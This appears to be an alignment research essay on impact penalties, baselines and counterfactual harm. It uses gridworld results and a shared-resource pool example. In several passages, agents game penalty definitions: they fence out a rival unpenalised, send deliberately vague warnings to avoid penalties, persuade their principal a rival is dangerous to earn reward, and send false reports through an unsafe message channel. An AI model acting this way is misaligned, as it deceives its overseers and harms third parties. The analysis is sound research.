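To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built a set of 5×5 grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander walk towards their own goal squares, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. Walls and movable boxes can block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's current goal and helping with that. The training reward never included the bystander's empowerment over three steps.

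The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that moved at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
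|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training gave similar results for the weaker assistants but very different results for the stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and removes it by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment calculates the user's prospects assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already accounts for the movement and has less reason to stop it. Assistants can thus restrain other agents when doing so helps with the task, even if no impact penalty encourages it.

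The researchers also prove a general condition for such harm. Some actions benefit the user but leave the bystander worse off by at least $\delta$. Let $\eta$ be how much more often the trained assistant chooses these actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time with later steps discounted. If the bystander's gains from everything else are at most $\epsilon$, the bystander loses overall whenever $\eta\delta > \epsilon$. The harm therefore depends on how often the assistant takes these actions as well as on whether the layout allows them. This fits the difference in results between the two kinds of training on the same layouts.

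This baseline differs from inaction because its reference assistant acts randomly. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box where it is, since freeing the bystander would never help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box, so leaving it there counts as a loss of empowerment for the bystander. Under an inaction baseline, the bystander would be trapped in both the actual and the reference world, so the assistant would incur no penalty. Comparison with a random assistant can detect a failure to help, but it needs more justification than comparison with inaction, because people would not normally choose random behaviour as a standard of care.

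The percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much, because the paper counts any decrease. The bystander also follows a fixed route-planning method and never learns to avoid or resist the assistant. The experiment therefore measures harm to another agent's options but leaves out the strategic reactions that concerned Turner.

In a preliminary test of a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested 110 layouts, including 106 where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum weighted the two people equally, and the researchers note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize.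 With several bystanders, the assistant would also have to know which actions each of them could take. At the pool, the designer would have to choose a weight for the rival, and equal weights would protect a hoarder's options as fully as anyone else's.

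## Resources that someone else would have taken anyway

Under an inaction baseline, the agent incurs no penalty if it waits while the rival empties the pool. It may also incur no penalty if it takes part of the pool for itself, because the rival would have taken those units anyway.

Suppose the agent takes one unit at every move. The pool is empty after step 5, and each side holds five units. In the initial inaction baseline, the rival empties the pool by step 10, so comparing the two worlds at step 10 shows no difference in free units. The table also gives a more ambitious plan, in which the agent builds the fence at its first move and then takes one unit per step in the rival's place.

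| What the agent does | Agent's units at step 10 | Free-unit deviation at step 10 | Free-unit deviations, steps 1 to 10 | Units in different hands at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes one unit every step | 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Builds the fence, then takes one unit every step | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The last column counts the units that would have to move between holders, including the pool, to turn the actual world into the baseline.

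If the designer applies the penalty at every step, the agent pays for the simpler plan, because the pool runs down faster than it does in the baseline. It still pays nothing for the fence. Once the rival is shut out, the agent removes units at exactly the rate the rival would have, so the number of free units matches the baseline at every step and the agent ends up with nine of the ten. The fence was expensive under this baseline only because it left a surplus in the pool, and here the agent takes the surplus. (The stepwise baseline with a rollout to step 10 does the reverse, penalizing the fence but not the simpler plan.)

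Recording who holds what solves this problem, but it counts every transfer. If the agent helped a family get five units that the rival would otherwise have taken, the figure would again be 5.

### Matching effects exactly

In 2018 Turner claimed that, under his scheme for assigning effects, a machine could not escape the penalty by blending its effects in with what was going to happen anyway. He imagined an asteroid that would strike the Earth by default. A machine that wanted to cause the same destruction would avoid the penalty only if it did so at the same time step, in the same way and to the same objects. Any extra damage would therefore still be penalized, even though the asteroid was coming.

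How well this works at the pool depends on how the designer describes an effect. If the description is "a unit leaves the pool at step 7", an agent that fences out the rival and takes the unit in its place matches the baseline perfectly. To distinguish the two cases, the description has to include who takes the unit as well as when.

Turner's claim also assumes perfect foresight. Suppose the designer can't predict the rival's timing exactly and decides to treat two effects as the same if they occur within five steps of each other. When the agent takes one unit per step, the tenth unit leaves the pool at step 5 instead of step 10, and the other units leave less than five steps early. If the description omits who took each unit, every departure matches one in the baseline, and the agent keeps its five units without penalty. If the designer allows no tolerance, every error in the forecast looks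 like an effect of the agent. Turner noted that a penalty for departing from the default events at each step would tie the machine to one particular history of the world.

### When "worse than otherwise" fails

An inaction baseline resembles the but-for test that lawyers and philosophers use for causation: an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The test gives a strange answer in cases of pre-emption, where one act brings about something that another act was about to bring about. An agent that takes units before the rival can is one such case. The test also fails in cases of overdetermination, where several acts are more than enough to produce the outcome, so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

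The most common definition of harm has the same weakness. It counts an act as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this definition into a formula:

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome, and $U$ the utility of the person affected. The designer chooses the default action $\bar a$ for comparison, and $P$ is the probability that $\bar a$ would have led to outcome $y^*$, given what actually happened. The agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets its aversion to harm. This has the form of an impact penalty with a loss-only measure, but the penalty applies to one person's welfare instead of the state of the world.

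The comparison can distinguish between actions that have the same average result. In one of the paper's examples, half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients.

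Dropping the comparison altogether would bring back a familiar problem. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice and is averse to any variation in her returns. The assistant passes up a trade that would certainly earn her another $10 and, if its aversion is strong enough, cancels her investment. It doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An agent with a starting-state baseline makes much the same mistake about resources a rival would have taken.

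The paper illustrates pre-emption with two thieves. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs either way, so the formula gives a harm of 0. The remedy is to measure harm only along chosen causal paths. If Eve's behaviour is held fixed at what she actually did, which was not to rob Bob, then without Alice's theft he would still have his clubs, so the theft counts as harm. The paper calls this the direct harm, and the harm along all paths the total harm. Turner had made nearly the same comparison by having the human act as if they had seen the machine carry out its plan.

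At the pool, let the person affected be an owner who values free units, and let the default action be waiting.

| What the agent does | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one unit every step (harm at step 10) | 0 | 5 |
| Builds the fence, then takes nine units (harm at step 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Sells the rival a pump at its first move (harm at step 5) | 4 | 0 |

Holding the rival's behaviour fixed makes the agent responsible for every unit the agent took. But this also excuses the agent for anything it does through the rival, so a penalty on direct harm would encourage scapegoating.

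Richens and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general, using two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which deters Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies quickly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story, and the paper accepts the view that she didn't in the second. It therefore applies direct harm to the theft. It applies total harm to the shooting because Alice shot Bob only to spare him the torture.

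An agent that takes five units for its own work resembles the thief, while an agent that takes them to keep them from a hoarder resembles the shooter. The free units and the holdings may be identical in both cases, so to choose the right path, the designer of an impact penalty would have to know why the agent took the units.

There is also little evidence of how the formula would work among competitors. Richens and colleagues applied it to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a slightly lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. They measured harm against giving no dose, in a setting where no one else would have given the drug.

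### Causes and entitlements

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles pre-emption in its definition of a cause. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we suppose the act didn't happen, but we may hold other facts as they actually were. In the paper's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball didn't in fact kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

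An act then harms someone if the person's utility is below a default level and the act, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The paper's example is a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Under this definition, the drone harmed the refugees even though they would have died anyway.

By the same reasoning, the agent is a cause of the empty pool. If we hold fixed the five units the rival actually took, five would be left without the agent. Whether this harms the owner depends on the default. If the owner is entitled to a pool with units in it, the agent has done harm. If everyone expected the pool to be used up by step 10, the agent has done no harm, because an empty pool is no worse than the default. Beckers and colleagues treat this flexibility as an advantage. A waiter who gets no tip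 is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

They also allow for an agent that does damage while preventing something worse. Their example is a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a more serious collision. The car harms its passenger, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have hurt him more. Suppose the agent at the pool shuts out the rival after the rival has taken one unit, then takes five and leaves four. If we hold the rival's taking fixed at one unit, nine would have been left had the agent taken nothing. But if the agent had waited, none would have been left. If the owner was entitled to more than four, the agent has harmed the owner without doing strict harm.

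Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principle for choosing the paths, so a modeller can adjust them until the answer looks right. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition from Beckers and colleagues counts too much as harm. They describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer goes in, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. Because the officer stayed out, the first sniper didn't shoot. If that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved.

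This objection has some force in the pool case, because a rule that can hold any fact fixed might blame an agent for failing to stop a rival it could never have stopped. The definition also takes a lot of computation to apply. Beckers and colleagues expect people to need only small causal models, but a market with thousands of agents would probably need a large one. Both proposals require someone to supply a standard first, such as what the agent should do by default or what the affected person could expect.

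### How people judge someone replaceable

People seem to hold a replaceable contributor less responsible, but still far more responsible than the but-for test would suggest. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, ran three experiments with 100 participants each. In each experiment, half of the participants read about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. The other half saw a machine that needs three types of gear. All three contributors were necessary and did equal work, but they differed in how many others could have replaced them. Participants rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 100.

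Responsibility ratings fell as the number of possible replacements rose, and the first replacement lowered them the most. In the second experiment, which varied how busy the replacements were, a craftsperson with four busy replacements received an average rating of 69.5, and one with four mostly free replacements received 63.3. Given the researchers' best estimate of how available the mostly free replacements seemed, there was a more than 99% chance that at least one of the four could have helped. The but-for test would assign close to 0 responsibility in that case. The researchers' fitted model predicts a rating of about 77 for someone with no replacement and about 64 for someone whose replacement is certain.

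Some participants didn't make even this adjustment. In the first experiment's ship condition, 18 of 50 participants gave ratings that better fitted a model in which replacements don't matter. All the outcomes in the experiments were good. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad outcomes, and cite an earlier experiment in which more people agreed to let a mouse die for money when they decided through a market than when they decided alone. Most people may therefore hold an agent somewhat less responsible for taking what a rival would have taken, but a deviation of 0 would be a much larger reduction than these participants made.

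### Ten systems and a threshold

Holding others' behaviour fixed helps with pre-emption because the rival changes its behaviour when the agent takes something, but it doesn't help when everyone has already acted.

Suppose ten AI systems share a pool of 10 units, which regrows only if at least three units remain. Each system takes one unit at the same moment, so the pool is emptied and cannot regrow. If any one system had stayed idle, one unit would have remained, still too few for regrowth. Each system's inaction baseline therefore includes the loss of the pool. If impact is measured by counting free units, each system has a deviation of 1 for the unit it took and nothing for the lost regrowth. Measuring direct harm gives the same result, since no system reacted to any other.

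The result is even stranger when fewer systems take units. If only eight systems take one each, two units remain and the pool collapses, though any one of the eight could have prevented this by staying idle. Each of the eight is therefore held responsible for the whole collapse, but if two more systems also take a unit, none of the ten is held responsible for any of it.

Under the definition of a cause that Beckers and colleagues use, any three of the ten takers jointly caused the collapse, because the pool would have regrown without those three. Each taker belongs to some of these 120 groups, so it is part of a cause but not a cause by itself. The definition doesn't measure how much each taker contributed.

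An earlier measure by Chockler and Halpern, which Wu and Gerstenberg describe, does give a number. It counts the other parties, $k$, that would have had to act differently before this one could tip the outcome, and sets responsibility at $1/(k+1)$. With ten takers, two others would have had to stay idle, so each system's responsibility is 1/3. The ten responsibilities add up to 10/3, so they are unsuitable for dividing one loss among the ten systems.

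### Dividing the loss

The Shapley value, which Turner thought might help with responsibility, does divide the loss. Economists use this method from cooperative game theory to share a joint gain or cost. The calculation adds the systems one at a time, in random order. The pool can survive seven takers, so it collapses when the eighth joins. Each of the ten systems is equally likely to be the eighth, so each gets one tenth of the loss.

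The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ participants and $v(S)$ is the loss if only the group $S$ acts. The term in square brackets is what participant $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the probability that exactly this group comes before $i$ in a random order. In the threshold case, a system makes a difference only to groups of seven. There are 36 such groups among the other nine systems, each with probability 1/360, which again gives 1/10.

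| Rule | Each of eight takers | Each of ten takers |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's measure | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/8 | 1/10 |

Shapley shares always add up to the total loss beyond what would have happened if nobody had acted. Participants who make the same difference to every group have the same share, and a participant who makes no difference to any group has a share of zero.

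The method also applies to the original pool. If the agent takes one unit per step, the pool is empty by step 10 whether either party acts alone or both act together, so the method assigns each of them five of the ten missing units. If the agent takes only two units, its share is one unit, because in half of the orders the rival comes first and would have taken those two units anyway. Being replaceable still reduces the agent's share, but no longer to zero.

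The calculation requires a value of $v$ for every possible group, including groups that never acted alone. Ten systems form 1,024 groups, and thirty form more than a billion. A designer can use a shortcut when all the systems are alike, as they are here, and can otherwise average over a random sample of orders. Both methods reduce the arithmetic, but the designer still has the harder job of forecasting what each group would have done without the others.

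The answer also depends on who counts as a participant, which the formula doesn't determine. If one company runs three of the ten systems and the designer treats it as a single participant, its share is 3/8, whereas its three systems counted separately would have 3/10 between them. If the designer instead adds to the ten separate systems the operator who gave them access to the pool, without which none could have taken anything, the operator receives 3/11 and each system's share drops to about 7%.

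Such shares may be a poor guide to decisions when the other agents have already acted. If nine systems have taken their units and can't return them, the tenth would save nothing by leaving one unit in a pool that will never regrow, but a penalty for a tenth of the collapse might stop it from putting that unit to good use. The but-for answer of zero seems right for that decision. It seems wrong when the other nine are still deciding, or when they will face a similar choice again and may respond to what the tenth does. An agent would need to know which situation it was in, and in a population of similar systems each might conclude that the others were already committed.

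Finally, the shares depend on $v(\varnothing)$, the loss if none of the ten systems acts. If the pool would have survived in that case, the shares add up to the whole loss from the collapse. If human users would have drained it anyway, or if developers would have replaced ten idle systems with ten others, the collapse would have happened by default and every share is 0. The same difficulty arose for Armstrong and Levinstein's single AI, whose makers would probably try again if it failed to start.

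## Must a low-impact agent either permit or counteract?

With an all-change measure and an inaction baseline, the agent waits while the rival empties the pool. With the starting-state baseline, it builds a fence. This suggests a general argument that a low-impact agent has only two courses open to it:

1. The baseline either includes the rival's gains or leaves them out.
2. If the baseline includes them, the agent incurs a penalty for stopping the rival, because the pool then holds more units than it does in the baseline.
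3. If the baseline leaves them out, the agent incurs a penalty for leaving the rival alone, because the pool then holds fewer.
4. Unless a task reward outweighs the difference, the agent does whatever incurs the smaller penalty.
5. The agent therefore either permits the rival's accumulation or counteracts it, and the baseline settles which.

Part of the conclusion is trivial, since any agent either stops the rival or doesn't. The substantive claim is that the designer makes that choice by picking a baseline, perhaps years before anyone knows who the rival will be.

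### Where the premises hold

The rival takes its units one at a time, so a baseline can include some and leave out others, although the opening premise treats the rival's gains as a whole. If the designer switches the agent on after the rival has taken six units, the starting-state baseline includes those six but not the remaining four. The argument therefore applies to each unit separately, so an agent could let the rival have some of the pool but not all of it.

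Whether stopping or permitting incurs a penalty depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline. The table's entries are for a permanent fence and exclude the one unit the rival takes before the agent can move.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Penalty for stopping the rival? | Penalty for leaving it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Free units, all changes or losses only | No | Yes |
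| Starting state | Relative reachability | Yes | Yes |
| Initial inaction | Free units, all changes | Yes | No |
| Initial inaction | Free units, losses only | No | No |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Free units, all changes or losses only | No | No |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Free units, all changes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Free units, losses only | No | No |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Attainable utility, all changes | Yes | No |

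The argument works as stated only where one answer is yes and the other is no. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline penalizes both the fence and the missing units, so the agent has to compare the two penalties, and the fence's is lower only from step 6. In the three cases with no penalty either way, the task reward decides. This avoids the argument's conclusion but is worrying, because the slightest reward would be enough for the agent to fence out a family as readily as a hoarder.

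The question is hardest for an agent with an all-change penalty and either an inaction baseline or a stepwise baseline with rollouts. Designers have good reasons to choose this combination, since it avoids clinginess and discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, but it also makes the agent permit a rival's accumulation of resources by default. Three proposals aim to make such an agent behave differently, and a fourth defends permitting the accumulation.

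### Ordering the agent to act

The simplest way to get different behaviour is for the agent's principal (the person or organisation it works for) to order it to stop the rival and reward it for doing so. This fits a division of labour Krakovna described on AXRP, in which designers use the task reward to specify what the agent should do and the impact penalty to specify what it should not do.

Suppose the designer uses the initial inaction baseline and applies the penalty once, at step 5. A fence built at the first move leaves nine units free against five in the baseline, so the order has to be worth more than 4 times the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.1, that is anything over 0.4. (If the penalty applied at every step, the order would have to be worth more than 10 times the weight by step 5.)

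The reward needed to make the agent stop a rival depends on how fast the rival is. A rival that takes two units per step would have emptied the pool by step 5. A fence at the first move would save eight units, so the order would have to be worth more than 0.8. An agent with a standing reward of 0.5 for stopping rivals would stop the slow rival but ignore the fast one. To set the reward properly, the principal needs a forecast of the damage, because the more serious the damage, the more reward it takes to overcome the penalty.

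A very large reward avoids this problem but makes the penalty useless. The largest possible deviation at step 5 is 5, which the agent would cause by destroying everything in the pool. If a fence were impossible and the order was simply to stop the rival, the agent would destroy the pool for any reward above 0.5. The useful range for the reward is between 0.4 and 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar difficulty in tuning the weight. Designers might lower it a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one with the next reduction. For an order worth 1, the safe range at the pool is a weight between 0.2 and 0.25. A designer who halved the weight repeatedly from 1 would go from 0.25, where the fence still brings no net reward, to 0.125, where destroying the pool already does.

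Instead of outweighing the penalty, designers could exempt the ordered effects from it, but Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this is difficult. In its example, a low-impact AI carries out one step in a plan to keep another AI from turning the Earth into paperclips. If the plan works, it affects many galaxies. The designers don't want those effects to swamp the measure, and they don't want the AI to carry out its step in the way least likely to succeed. But if they exempt everything that follows from completing the task, they exempt too much. An AI ordered to paint all cars pink could use self-replicating pink nanomachines, and their further spread would count as a consequence of the paint job, just as people noticing their pink cars would.

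People accept one of these consequences and not the other, but a rule based on what people accept would need the knowledge of human values that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbital considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Nearly any method of painting a car pink leads people to notice, and very few lead to replicating machines. The article's counterexample is an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, which should try to prevent any release of radioactivity rather than aim for the amount that a typical shutdown would release. The same problem arises at the pool, because most ways of stopping the rival would also cut off anyone who depends on it, and a principal might want the agent to take unusual care to avoid that.

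Armstrong and Levinstein had a more elaborate way to get an ordered effect. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but a single low-impact AI won't aim it, because saving the planet is a very large impact. They split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies one coordinate and measures her impact only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate changes nothing and she is willing to do it. Bob does the same with the other coordinate, and the laser hits. The penalty still discourages each AI from doing anything else of consequence. However, the arrangement depends on neither AI finding out that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined if they can see each other, so the method suits two sealed advisers better than an agent standing beside a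 pool.

All these arrangements leave people to decide whether the effect is worth having. That decision is easy with an asteroid but harder with a rival, because the principal may want the units too. A company could order its agent to fence out a competitor as easily as a regulator could order one to fence out a hoarder, and the penalty would be the same. The agent also has a reason to seek such an order when the reward for following it exceeds the penalty. If the penalty for the fence is 0.4 and the reward is 0.45, the agent gains 0.05 by convincing its principal that the rival is dangerous.

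The agent could ask for guidance instead of waiting for an order. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a signal that the designer should give feedback, especially when the task reward and the penalty conflict. Arbital proposes a similar fallback, in which the AI lists a plan's large impacts for its operators in order of size. This would flag a fence before the agent built it, but not the rival's acquisitions, because waiting has zero impact under an inaction baseline. A designer could have the agent also calculate impact against the starting state, which would show five units missing at step 5, and use that figure only for reports. The agent would gain nothing by fencing, since the second figure doesn't affect its reward, though the report itself can have consequences.

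### Warning someone else

A warning seems like an ideal compromise between permitting and counteracting. The agent sends a short message to the owner of the pool, the owner decides what to do, and the agent never acts directly on the rival.

With rollouts, however, the penalty covers the message's consequences. Suppose the agent sends the warning at its first move and the owner shuts the rival out after it has taken its second unit. At step 5, eight units are then free instead of five, so the deviation is 3, compared with 4 for the fence. By step 10, the deviations are 8 for the warning and 9 for the fence. The warning incurs a slightly smaller penalty only because the owner acts more slowly than the agent.

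The penalty also falls if the owner is likely to ignore the message. If the owner is equally likely to ignore it or act on it, and the designers average over both possibilities, the deviation at step 5 is 1.5. Suppose the designers give the agent a reward of 0.2 for every report it sends, to encourage openness. At a weight of 0.1, a clear warning that the owner is sure to act on carries a penalty of 0.3, more than the reward, so the agent won't send it. A vague warning with a one-in-ten chance of action carries a penalty of 0.03, so the agent sends that instead.

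Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the warning, but it also doesn't penalize any other act whose effects come later. The loss-only version doesn't penalize the warning either, but it also stops penalizing the fence. Turner's scheme for assigning effects treats the owner's response as the owner's decision, so it doesn't penalize the warning, but for the same reason it doesn't penalize selling the rival a pump. An all-change measure penalizes a rescue as much as an equal amount of damage. If the reward is large enough for the agent to send a warning that saves three units, an equal reward is large enough for it to help the rival take three extra units by step 5.

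Armstrong and Levinstein deal with messages by exempting them. If the AI is off, a simpler system in its place sends a random message, so any message $O$ could in principle have appeared without the AI. The penalty then compares worlds that contain the same message:

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

If the owner reads "shut out the rival" whether the AI is on or off, the gate closes either way, and the warning adds no impact penalty. The penalty still covers anything else the AI does. But the AI can now write anything in the message, including a false report that a harmless neighbour is draining the pool. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an unsafe output channel and say that the message can still be very dangerous.

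They refine this by conditioning on success instead of on the text. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and its users announce a year later that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's advice made them rich with a world in which a random message happened to do so. The AI can pick a winner, but its world must otherwise look like one in which the users were lucky. If it chooses one stock out of a thousand and the announcement means this stock did best, a random choice would have succeeded with probability 1/1,000.

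This method would suit a warning well, since the owner could announce that the pool had survived. But it can only make the pool's survival more likely if the pool sometimes survives without the AI. In the running example the rival never fails, so there is no such case to compare against. If the rival had a 1% chance of breaking down after its second unit, the agent could bring about the same eight free units without penalty, as long as nothing else was out of place.

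### Replacing inaction with a safe policy

A baseline doesn't have to be inaction. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and they point out that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for an agent driving on a highway. They consider the stepwise baseline particularly unsuitable for tasks like driving, because at every step it compares the agent with a driver who has just let go of the controls.

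They suggest that experts could instead design a policy known to be safe. For the car, this policy might be to keep to its lane and brake for obstacles. Braking would then match the baseline, and driving into a pedestrian would deviate from it.

At the pool, a safe policy might let the rival take five units and then block it from taking more. The baseline has five free units from step 5 onwards. The table uses the all-change measure.

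| What the agent does | Free units after step 10 | Deviation at step 10 | Total deviation, steps 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits throughout | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Builds the fence at its first move | 9 | 4 | 30 |
| Builds the fence at its fifth move | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best course is now to let the rival have half the pool and protect the rest, so it neither permits everything nor stops the rival at once. This is the clearest escape from the dilemma, and it works because the designer chose a baseline that allows the rival five units. If the rival is a family that needs six, the agent will still stop them at five.

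The agent will also do this without being asked. Krakovna's test for interference is whether an agent with no task reward would follow the baseline policy. An agent that passes the test leaves everyone alone if the policy is inaction. But if the policy is to close the gate after the fifth unit, the agent will close it, and the definition doesn't count that as interference. Krakovna said on AXRP that the definition needs a baseline policy.

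Writing a safe policy is difficult even when everyone agrees about what is safe. Lindner and colleagues say that it can take a long time and isn't always feasible, and that designers must solve this problem before they can use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. With a stepwise baseline, the policy has to be safe from any state the agent might reach, including many that the experts never considered. A rival makes this harder because it can adapt. If it learns that the gate closes after the fifth unit, it may buy units from someone who still has access.

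In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training the policy instead of writing it. A deliberately "dumber" policy would replace inaction in the stepwise comparison and help capture what should normally happen. The agent would improve on this policy while staying close to it. Such a policy would probably keep a car on the road. Its response to a rival would depend on the training examples. If ordinary caretakers had always let people draw from the pool, the policy would let a hoarder draw from it too.

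In a 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna regarded the question as unsettled. She noted that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning in toy environments but not in the real world. She expected future impact measures to keep the idea of counting available options, but would not have been surprised by a baseline nobody had yet thought of. She also acknowledged that there might be no good answer.

### Limiting only the agent's own power

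A designer can also accept that the agent will permit the rival to accumulate resources, and argue that this is the right behaviour. Turner comes closest to this view. In his exchange with Koen Holtman under Vika's post, he said impact measures have at least two purposes: to stop AI systems from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, and to prevent ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He thought the second was hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent, and that it would be enough for each AI not to gain much power for itself.

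There is a good case for this position. To stop a determined rival, an agent has to be stronger than the rival in some respect, and the limit exists to keep the agent from becoming strong. For example, attainable utility with a rollout penalizes the fence because it puts nine units within the agent's own reach. Relaxing the limit so that the agent could restrain rivals would also relax it for an agent that wanted the units. The designer of a weak agent can leave restraining rivals to courts and regulators, who have to answer for their decisions.

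The limit also requires the designer to specify much less. Turner thought that a clean solution to power-seeking would not need to describe what things in the world mean to people, whereas a full solution to side effects would. To illustrate the difficulty with side effects, he described a vase on the other side of the planet. An agent that measures only its own prospects will never notice that someone has broken the vase, or that a distant rival is filling a warehouse, unless it might one day want what is inside the warehouse.

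Holtman agreed that capable agents tend to seek power, but he thought the main danger came from several of them interacting. Turner asked whether he meant that the AI itself needed a model of other agents' power. Holtman said that this concerned him less, and that researchers needed such a model to understand the situation. In his own work, he had defined a safety property about control because whoever controls an agent's future reward function has power over the agent and indirectly over its resources. To state this property, he had to add elements to his model that the agent's reward function didn't need.

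Their positions are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Turner's claim is about what one agent's penalty must include, while Holtman's is about what people must measure to know whether the outcome is safe. At the pool, an agent that waits passes Turner's test, but a record of both parties' holdings would show that the rival has everything. Turner's answer is adequate if every agent that could empty the pool has the same limit, or if somebody else is watching those that don't. The running example meets neither condition, since the rival has no penalty and only the agent is there to stop it.

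### What happens by default

Unlike Turner, Krakovna defends permitting by appealing to responsibility. In the comments on her post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should first judge the baseline, since a change deserves a penalty when the default is what should happen, but the agent ought to change a default that should not happen, such as a car killing a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that the baseline is meant only to show what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for effects it didn't cause.

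adamShimi objected that killing someone by not acting feels different from merely not killing someone by not acting. Krakovna thought that the wording produced part of this feeling, because "killing" already implies responsibility. She suggested comparing it with "someone dying while you are doing nothing", and asked whether the question survived without the word. She also relied on her comparison with an agent that nobody deploys, which isn't responsible for a death in the meantime.

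The comparison is convincing for a bystander, and it applies to the agent at the pool, which had no part in the rival's plans. It doesn't apply to adamShimi's car, at least when the agent itself has accelerated, because the car would not be moving if nobody had deployed it. The question remains even if we avoid the word "killing" and say only that the agent set the car in motion, could have stopped it and didn't. Krakovna's post uses a similar case against the stepwise baseline. Her reasoning about responsibility therefore supports an inaction baseline that runs from the start, but not one that restarts after each action.

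Taken literally, her comparison can even require the agent to counteract a rival. Suppose the owner dismissed the pool's watchman because the agent was coming, and the watchman would have shut the rival out after it took its third unit. If nobody had deployed the agent, seven units would still be free at step 5. If the agent waits, only five are free, a deviation of 2 that grows to 7 by step 10. The least-penalized policy is to build the fence at the third move, as the watchman would have done. If the baseline is instead an idle agent, the watchman is gone in both worlds and waiting incurs no penalty. An agent that replaces a human guard therefore has different incentives under two baselines that most papers treat as nearly the same.

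On AXRP, Krakovna gave another reason to let defaults stand, based on the close connection between interference and human autonomy. An agent that prevents others from using up options may try to control its surroundings, including people. This is a strong reason not to take away someone's sushi. It is less clearly a reason to let a rival AI accumulate resources, since that may itself reduce what people are free to do.

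### Doing and allowing harm

Philosophers have long argued about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* says that if there is no difference, there can be no objection to bombing innocent civilians when this would minimize total deaths in a war, but there should be an outcry over the failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, believe doing harm is no worse than allowing it, while almost all of their opponents disagree.

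An inaction baseline treats allowing harm as less bad than doing it, since the agent is penalized for the units it takes and not for those it lets the rival take. With an all-change measure, the agent is also penalized for saving the pool, although people who think allowing harm is less bad than doing it don't usually think preventing harm is a fault. A loss-only measure is closer to the ordinary view, because the agent is free to help but has no duty to. adamShimi's proposal is nearer to consequentialism, since the agent would have to know which outcomes are good before it could tell whether to change them.

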